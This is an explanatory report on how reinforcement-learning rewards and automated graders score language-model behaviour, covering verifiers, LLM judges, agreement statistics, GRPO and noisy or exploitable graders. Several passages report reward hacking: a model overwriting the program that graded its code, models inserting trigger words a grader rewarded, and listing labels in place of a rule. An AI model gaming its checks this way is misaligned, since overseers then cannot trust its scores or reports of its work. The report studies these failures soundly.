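# Measurable rewards and the limits of automated graders for subjective AI behaviour

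## Rewards, graders and what it means to measure behaviour

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and later training stages shape how it answers people. In one of these later stages, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns depends on which qualities earn high scores, and some qualities are far easier to score than others.

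Suppose a user asks a model to "fix this bug" in a folder of code and, separately, to "tell my colleague the project is failing". To check the bug fix, a developer can run the tests that failed before the model's change and see whether they now pass. This takes little time, and anyone who repeats it should get the same result. There is no such test for the message. A good message is honest about the trouble, spares the colleague needless humiliation and suits a working relationship the model knows almost nothing about. Two sensible managers might prefer different drafts. A person or another model has to read the message and form an opinion, which must then be turned into a number before training can use it.

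### The training loop and its graders

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the training loop as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. The adjustment changes the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine which word comes next. If the policy writes eight bug fixes and three pass the tests, the adjustment makes text like those three more likely. Because the score contains no information about why the three worked, whatever tends to accompany a high score becomes common over many rounds, whether or not it caused the success.

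The loop runs in the same way whatever supplies the score. A grader is anything that does so, and developers use four kinds.

- **Programs.** A grader that checks an output against a fixed fact or procedure, such as an answer key or a test suite, is a verifier. In one of Lambert's examples the question is the sum of all primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract the final number and compare it with 77.
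- **Reward models.** A reward model is a second neural network that learns from human choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Lambert's example here is an explanation of opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness matter and no definitive answer exists.
- **LLM judges.** An LLM judge is a language model with written instructions to score an answer or pick the better of two, often against a rubric, meaning a list of criteria.
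- **People.** Human graders are slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes Claude, still treats them as the standard for calibrating the model-based kind.

Usage in the field is looser than this list. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images as well as text, divides its rewards into verifiable and non-verifiable, but its verifiable rewards include a language model used as an "answer verifier" for general visual tasks. That verifier is an LLM judge, which can misread an answer in ways that are impossible when a grader only compares two numbers.

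### From checkable to subjective

Summing primes is a checkable task, meaning that a verifier can decide success with little effort and few errors. Bug fixing is only partly checkable. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for real bugs and feature requests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or broke other code, and some failed to fix the problem.

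The maintainers' judgements were noisy. They accepted only 68% of the original human patches, all of which had been merged into those projects, and METR's "about half" already allows for this. The AI patches came from models released up to late 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since. Passing the tests is still a different standard from being acceptable to a maintainer, and only the tests run automatically.

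Tests can also give wrong results on the narrower question. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require details that weren't in the instructions. Others check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

Many requests mix the two sorts of success. Anthropic outlines a grader for a customer-service model handling a frustrated customer's refund. A program checks the database to see whether the refund went through and the ticket closed, while an LLM judge assesses whether the model showed empathy. Success is more subjective for the message to the colleague. A program could confirm that the message mentions the missed deadline, but no verifier exists for the quality that matters most, and competent people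 can disagree about it.

### Hard to define, slow to check, disputed

"Subjective" is often a label for three separate difficulties, and a task can have any one of them without the others.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a procedure from the social sciences for measuring qualities that can be hard to define. The evaluator first narrows a broad idea to an explicit definition, then ties the definition to things an observer can see, and only then builds the measuring instrument. For text that demeans social groups, observable signs include comparisons of a group to an animal or a disease, which annotators can count.

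Tact can be partly measured this way. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts rate 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts reached 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply contained, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience. LLM judges came close to the experts' level of agreement overall and did poorly on much the same questions. The parts of tact that are visible in the text are therefore much more measurable than the parts that require a guess about someone's inner state.

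A quality may instead be clear enough but slow to check. By spring it will be clear whether the colleague's team has rescued the project, but nobody can know that on the day of the message. Training needs a score long before then, so the grader has to score a proxy for the result that is visible now.

Experts may also disagree with each other. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three psychiatrists 360 AI replies to invented mental-health prompts, a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to align their ratings. Across the rubric's eight qualities, differences between the replies accounted for only about 9% to 30% of the variation in scores; the rest came from the raters and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD.

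The raters disagreed most about whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 because hardly any stated outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought a suggestion to seek professional help was enough. Three raters cannot represent a profession, but their interviews suggest that the gap was not due to carelessness. Each of these two already had a clear definition, so a sharper one would not have made them agree, and averaging their scores gives a number that neither would defend.

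### Reliability, validity and error rates

A grader is reliable if it gives the same score to the same or equivalent material, and valid if the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run AI marking for schools, illustrate the difference in *The black box of AI assessment* with a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers will agree on the result, but it is weak evidence of how well a child writes. An AI marker that measured only essay length would be even more reliable.

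LLM judges show a milder version of this fault. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and tested whether seven judges changed their verdicts on whether the claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit altered only the style, the judges correctly kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit made the claim overreach, for instance by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins", the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. A judge's consistency is therefore poor evidence that it detects changes that matter. The experiment covers only overclaiming, and judges may do better on other qualities.

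A larger panel of judges does not guarantee validity either. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 items, and combining the judges did not help. But the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, so it is unclear whose standard the judges should have met.

Where the right answer is known, error rates describe a grader more exactly. Take a grader that flags deceptive transcripts, meaning records of what a model said and did:

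- The **false-positive rate** is the share of honest transcripts that the grader wrongly flags.
- The **false-negative rate** is the share of deceptive transcripts that it misses.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are correct.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the grader has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It catches 18 of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags about 20 of the 980 honest ones, so fewer than half of its roughly 38 flags are right despite its seemingly low error rates.

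### Why raw agreement misleads

Often nobody knows the right answer, so researchers report how often two graders agree. For rare behaviour, that figure can be nearly worthless. If two graders read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags 20, but only 5 of those are the same, they agree on 97% of the transcripts even though they both flagged only 5 of the 35 that either of them flagged.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
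|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **A does not flag** | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A and B give the same verdict on 5 + 965 = 970 transcripts, which is 97.0% agreement. Nearly all of this agreement comes from the 965 transcripts that neither flagged. A broken grader that never flagged anything would agree with A on 98.0% of transcripts, and so would look better than B.

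Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that luck would produce if each grader kept its own rate of flagging but flagged at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Each grader flags 2% of transcripts. By chance, both would flag a given transcript with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so Pₑ = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.9700 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0092 / 0.0392, or about 0.23. The graders' agreement is therefore a little under a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of graders.

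Similar rates of raw agreement can mean quite different things, depending on how much agreement chance alone would produce. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two LLM judges with a shared decision rubric agreed on 96.3% of replies, with a kappa of 0.942. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on only a little over a third of the replies, and that the judges achieved about 94% of the remaining possible agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or calls a tie. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by at least 33.8 percentage points for every judge. A judge with 85% raw agreement on that test has a kappa of about 0.48.

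Kappa is unreliable when violations are very rare, because Pₑ comes close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests coding agents for overstepping their permissions, reports a kappa of 0.85 between one LLM judge and human annotators on improper file reading, and −0.02 for the same judge on exhausting computer resources. The agents hardly ever exhausted resources, so the second figure provides little evidence about the judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures, though the full table of counts is more informative than either.

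An average over several criteria can hide as much as a raw percentage does. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) had three LLM judges vote on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote matched the human consensus with an overall kappa of 0.74. Kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, which a reader can check directly in the text, but only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished what the user had said.

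### Measuring with a grader and training with it

A grader's mistakes cause different problems depending on whether it is used for measurement or training. If an LLM judge overrates the tact of any message that opens with a compliment, a researcher who uses it to measure a finished model will get some scores wrong, but can correct the average once the flaw is discovered. Training on the same judge's scores changes the model itself. Messages that open with a compliment score higher, so each update makes such openings more likely, and after enough rounds almost every message has one. This raises the average score without making the messages more informative.

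The score in this example is a proxy reward, a number that training uses in place of the quality it stands for. Raising the number without raising the quality is called reward hacking. Schools had this problem long before AI developers did. Christodoulou and Wheadon use the term "washback" for the effect of a test on teaching, and note that if an AI marker rewarded only long-windedness, teachers would end up teaching students to be long-winded. They have so far found no way to game their own AI judges, but they also sell those judges and so have an interest in the result. Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument valid in one context needs to be checked again in another, and using a grader to train a model instead of measuring it is a large change of context.

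All this suggests that a model should improve fastest where its developers can score it cheaply and accurately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, likewise says that developers can trust a program's verdict but have to watch a learned model's score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds rewards substantially harder to design for tasks without an answer key, such as ethical deliberation. Designing them is still possible, though, and a statistical survey that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Do models in fact improve more at fixing bugs than at breaking bad news?

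The other question is whether safety graders are limited in the same way as graders of tone and tact, and if so, how far anyone can rely on their scores. Developers use automated graders to check transcripts for deception, harmful advice, unwarranted refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some of these are close to checkable, since a refusal is usually easy to see in the transcript. But deception may depend on what the model had reason to believe, and whether advice is harmful may depend on who receives it.

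## How a checkable result becomes a training signal

A verifier usually scores each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training has to turn those scores into changes to billions of parameters. Many developers do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same question.

### One step of GRPO

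Suppose the policy attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

- Correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

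The update raises the probability of every word in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of every word in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine sound steps and one mistake, all ten therefore become less likely. Each correct answer counts three times as much as a wrong one because there are a third as many, so the total push up equals the total push down. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from shifting any word's probability (clipping), and usually penalises the policy for drifting far from an earlier version.

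When all eight attempts score alike, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one, and the group's standard deviation scales its strength. With k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. For a group of eight, it is 0.50 when four answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none or all are.

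Groups of attempts often provide no training signal because every attempt gets the same result. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight attempts in a group. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that the attempts would all succeed or all fail in 44% of groups of eight. They also calculate that a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69 attempts to provide 95% of the signal that a very large group would give, while a problem with a 50% success rate needs only 11. Besides a verifier, developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the current policy solves only some of the time.

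Two later methods handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more questions to replace them.

### From Tülu 3 to scaling laws

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy received 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise, on about 30,000 prompts covering school maths, competition maths, and instructions with constraints that a program could check. The team used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results worse. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert recalls that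 he and his co-authors first planned to name the method after "ground truth" rewards, but changed the name because a test can check code even when many different programs would be correct.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained without any human examples of reasoning, rewarding it only for correct final answers and for using the required format. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

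Other developers followed quickly, and Lambert lists 25 more notable reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone. Researchers then began to study how much additional computing power improves performance. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve in which performance eventually reaches a plateau, and finds that the plateau's height depends on the training method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds about the same improvement, fits most runs equally well because few get near the plateau. Both rules reliably predict maths results up to about twice the compute used to fit them. They predict coding and planning results less well, so a verifier alone does not make progress predictable.

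### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalised from this experience in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which the table applies to the bug fix and the awkward message to a colleague, assuming that an LLM judge scores the message.

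| Property | Bug fix, scored by tests | Message, scored by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Largely | No |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Usually | Yes |
| Scale: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes |
| Low noise: the score closely tracks quality | Depends on the tests | Doubtful |
| Graded reward: solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Yes |

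An LLM judge can grade messages quickly and at scale, and it can give each one a graded score. But it doesn't create agreement about what a good message is, and without that agreement it is hard even to say how noisy the judge is. If Wei's list is right, the disadvantage of subjective targets lies in agreement and noise.

As stated, the claim is too vague to be a law. Verifiability and ease of training have no agreed units, so nobody can test whether they are proportional, and "will be solved" has no deadline. Wei does make a more specific forecast, that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

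His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has gone on to solve them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the pattern partly reflects which tasks get benchmarks. A task that isn't easy to check rarely gets one, and without a benchmark there is no record of AI solving the task or failing to. A fair test would track AI's progress on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't, using a measure that doesn't favour either.

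Verification also isn't always enough. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a huge number by multiplying the factors and confirming that they are prime, but no known method lets ordinary computers factor very large numbers quickly. A wrong guess gives almost no clue about how to improve it, so the task lacks Wei's fifth property. Lack of initial success is a more general obstacle. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in its mathematical model of GRPO, a policy that never produces a correct answer to a question can't learn to produce one, however good the verifier is.

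Verifier's law is best read as a tendency. A plausible cause is that a fast, accurate check allows many updates in roughly the right direction. These updates help a great deal once the policy succeeds some of the time.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Wei's argument starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But he notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

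People disagree about how general the asymmetry is, and much depends on what the checker has to establish. A competent engineer can usually confirm a security flaw that someone else has pointed out. Confirming that a program has no flaws is far harder, because that claim covers every input an attacker might try. Optimists answer that a checker can ask for more than the solution itself. If a program isn't obviously safe, the checker can ask for a simpler one or a proof. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes, but easy if whoever made the number also provides the primes.

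Sceptics reply that some true claims have no short proof, and that a solver under pressure to pass will find the cases the checker gets wrong. For training, the sceptics' point seems more important. A test suite tries only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass and earn the same reward as a right one. Training can make such programs more common even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

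Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This is often worthwhile, since one key can be used to grade millions of attempts, but it moves the hard work to whoever writes the key.

### What random grading errors cost

Suppose the grader makes random mistakes. It passes a fraction *a* of wrong answers (the false-positive rate) and fails a fraction *b* of right ones (the false-negative rate). The average reward is then 1 − *b* for a right answer and *a* for a wrong one, so the expected gap between them shrinks from 1 with a perfect grader to 1 − *a* − *b*.

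Suppose both error rates are 20% in the example with two correct answers out of eight. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, a gap of 0.6. The expected share of answers that pass is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, so the standard deviation of the rewards is about √(0.35 × 0.65), or 0.477. The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers falls from 1 / 0.433 = 2.31 to 0.6 / 0.477 = 1.26.

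Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages the same overall spread in both cases. The signal has therefore become 1.84 times weaker against the same amount of noise. Averaging over n times as many samples reduces noise by a factor of √n, so recovering the original signal-to-noise ratio takes 1.84², or about 3.4, times as many samples. (This treats the group as large. In a real group of eight, the figures vary a good deal from one group to the next.)

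Rad and colleagues build a theory of training on the same quantity, 1 − a − b. If it is positive, the policy improves. If it is zero, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often and the policy drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones and the policy gets worse. They trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and it switched from improving to getting worse where the theory predicted. They describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends.

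That conclusion assumes unlimited training, but real training is limited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors, including the one by Rad and colleagues. In that study, with 1 − a − b set to 0.3, the model scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. The formula suggests one reason why false positives do more harm. If right answers are rare, as in the example, the grader sees more wrong answers that it could pass by mistake than right answers that it could reject. A false-positive rate of 40% with no false negatives then leaves an advantage gap of 1.21, while a false-negative rate of 40% with no false positives leaves 1.68.

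Some policies tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the simple theory does not predict. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well when 60% of the answer key was randomly wrong, but at 90% it did worse than training on a single problem with a correct answer.

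If developers know the error rates, they can correct the average reward by subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a − b. This restores the expected gap to 1 but also magnifies the noise, so it can't recover lost information. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction to the policy update, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on maths. The method assumes that the grader's errors don't depend on the particular question or answer.

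### Errors that repeat

Graders often break that assumption. A program that doesn't recognise 0.5 as 1/2 will make the same mistake every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, four set-ups of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same collection of correct answers written in different forms.

If the grader in the eight-attempt example passes any answer containing a certain word, and one of the six wrong answers contains it, three answers score 1. The wrong one gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two right ones. Taking more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. With 800 attempts in the same proportions, every wrong answer containing the word would still get +1.29.

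Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They started with a perfect grader for long sums with decimals and deliberately added errors to it, so they could still measure the policy's true accuracy throughout training.

Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected answers with a common piece of formatting, the models stopped using that formatting and caught up. When the grader rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

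Consistent false positives did more harm. When the grader passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models could easily put "Certainly" in front of a correct solution, but with "python" they began writing Python-like code and making up its output, so the reward strengthened a habit that ruined their arithmetic.

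The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. In another version, the grader accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the truth. Restricting it to errors on one side reduced the number of false positives at the start but made the final result worse. For the planted words, the outcome depended on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared at the beginning and whether it usually went with right answers. Alternating with the perfect grader helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to get stalled runs improving again, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

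Wrong answer keys are another repeated error. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a maths dataset that earlier researchers had used as "100% incorrect" and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After they removed these, training on the wrong answers gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on a clean key, and no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in a box. Existing corrections for random noise didn't help. They also checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62%. Training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

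Robustness to random errors is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the errors that real graders make.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Random rewards are unrelated to correctness, so 1 − a − b is zero and the policy should learn nothing from them. The gain must have come from something other than information in the rewards.

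One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of a model trained on meaningless rewards and found signs that training had activated memorised answers. The same pattern appeared in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in the Llama and OLMo models.

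Memorisation may not be the full explanation. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. One of Qwen's habits is reasoning in code, which helps with maths. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the paper, the clipping effect is too small to provide a signal, some models outside the Qwen family also improve, and a model's initial strength matters more.

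The studies used different prompts, models and settings, so the cause is still unclear. But the original gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. Improvement on a benchmark older than the model is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, especially without a comparison run using random rewards.

### Weak tests and gameable tests

Maths checkers mostly fail by rejecting right answers, while software tests more often accept wrong ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how accepting wrong answers affects training. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a replacement set of about a hundred per task.

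The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two copies ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, while the rest failed the stricter tests for reasons other than faults in the code. Training had not taught the policy to exploit the tests, since the untrained model already produced the same errors and wrong programs made up a steady share of the rewarded ones from the start.

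This is reassuring only for small models and short training runs. Zhang's largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, Helff and colleagues used logic puzzles whose solution is a general rule, with a checker that tested only whether the model labelled the examples correctly. Trained models sometimes listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule. One model did so on 74% of the hard puzzles. This shortcut became more common with longer training and more reasoning effort.

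A policy can cheat even more easily if it can edit its own grader. Wu and Tang let a model overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Rajan set an automated attacker against SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. That experiment doesn't measure how often a policy in training would find such a patch.

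Even a formal proof checker such as Lean has this weakness, because it can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means what its author intended. Developers have had success on particular tasks by writing better tests and by preventing the policy from accessing the grader. However, Gupta and Joshi found no defence that had been shown to handle random, repeated and exploitable errors together. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few trained anything larger than 32 billion parameters.

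### One bit per attempt

Even a perfect verifier gives little information, as the philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and it carries that much only when the policy succeeds half the time. At the 25% success rate in the example, it carries about 0.81 bits, and at 5%, about 0.29.

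Ord estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about three bits of information during most of the earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. An attempt at a hard maths problem may take 10,000 tokens before the verifier returns a single bit. Ord guesses that a long software task takes a million tokens, which would make the information available per token roughly a million times lower than in text prediction. It falls further as tasks get longer.

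Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit can raise them. A bit of information about whether a solution worked may also be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a trivial web comment. Reinforcement learning has clearly produced large gains despite the limit. Ord hypothesises that the limit makes those gains narrow, with models improving greatly on the tasks they train on and less elsewhere.

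Wei says that verifiable tasks allow many updates "where each step has a lot of signal", but Ord's figures suggest that the signal is reliable and contains little information. A reward model or LLM judge that returns one score per attempt also gives very little information for the compute it uses. A rubric with twenty yes-or-no criteria could provide up to twenty bits, but only to the extent that the criteria are independent and the judge applies them correctly.

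## How tone and judgement are turned into rewards

GRPO needs only a number for each draft of the message to the colleague. No test suite exists to produce that number, but it can come from people who compare drafts, a language model that reads them, a checklist, or a count of some later event. Each of these sources adds its own errors.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

People who rate responses out of ten tend to shift their standards as they go. Choosing the better of two responses is easier, so developers usually use raters' choices to train reward models to score the preferred response higher.

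The scores are linked to the choices by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two drafts, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose draft A opens with the missed deadline and then offers help, while draft B leaves the deadline until the fourth paragraph. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts a 69% chance that a rater will choose A. If the rater chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly, in proportion to the 31% chance that the rater would choose B. If the rater chooses B, training narrows the gap more than twice as much, in proportion to the 69%. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score new drafts without anyone reading them.

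Only differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, so a high score means only that raters would probably choose the draft over one with a lower score, not that the draft is good. Some patterns of preference don't fit the formula. If most raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. The reward model also has to extrapolate when a draft is unlike any that raters compared, and training may well lead the policy to write such drafts.

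### What a grader can learn when raters disagree

The raters who compared answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, agreed with each other on about 75% of pairs. The highest accuracy a grader trained on such labels can reach depends on why the raters disagree, and is not necessarily 75%.

Raters may disagree because they make mistakes. Suppose every pair has a better draft, and each rater spots it with the same probability p. Two raters agree if both spot it or both miss it, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, which makes p about 0.854. A grader that always spotted the better draft would match any one rater's label on about 85% of pairs, while a second rater would match it on 75%. Training on many labels can bring a grader close to always spotting the better draft, because the mistakes average out. In the notation used for random grading errors, 1 − a − b is about 0.71 for these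 labels, so learning is slower but goes in the same direction.

In some pairs, neither option may be better. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and choose effectively at random on the other half, they again agree 75% of the time, but now even the best possible grader matches a rater's label on only 75% of pairs, and more labels won't raise that figure. Little is lost, though, because raters had no shared preference to learn on the pairs the grader gets wrong.

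Raters may also disagree because they want different things. If 85% of them always prefer a gentle message and 15% always prefer a blunt one, two raters still agree about 75% of the time. The reward model learns to favour gentle messages, and more labels only make it more confident. This kind of disagreement arose among the psychiatrists who judged whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, since each had a settled standard.

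An agreement rate of 75% doesn't tell a developer how much a grader can learn, because raters may disagree through mistakes, arbitrary guesses or settled differences in taste. Asking the same raters to label the same pairs again would help separate these causes, since mistakes and guesses often change on a second reading and settled tastes mostly don't.

Human graders still disagree when they are experts and the questions are narrower. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test, an LLM judge marks replies to medical questions against criteria that physicians wrote. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared three leading models with human graders on medical and scientific criteria of this sort. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. That is within the range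 of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and a similar benchmark, PRBench. Once a judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, single expert labels can hardly show whether a newer judge is better.

### Scores and comparisons from LLM judges

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises answers and chooses between them according to a fixed list of written principles, and these choices replace many of the human labels. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) contrasts such principles, which apply to every prompt, with rubrics written for one prompt. A general principle such as "be considerate" is easy to reuse, but the judge still has to work out what would be considerate towards a particular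 colleague.

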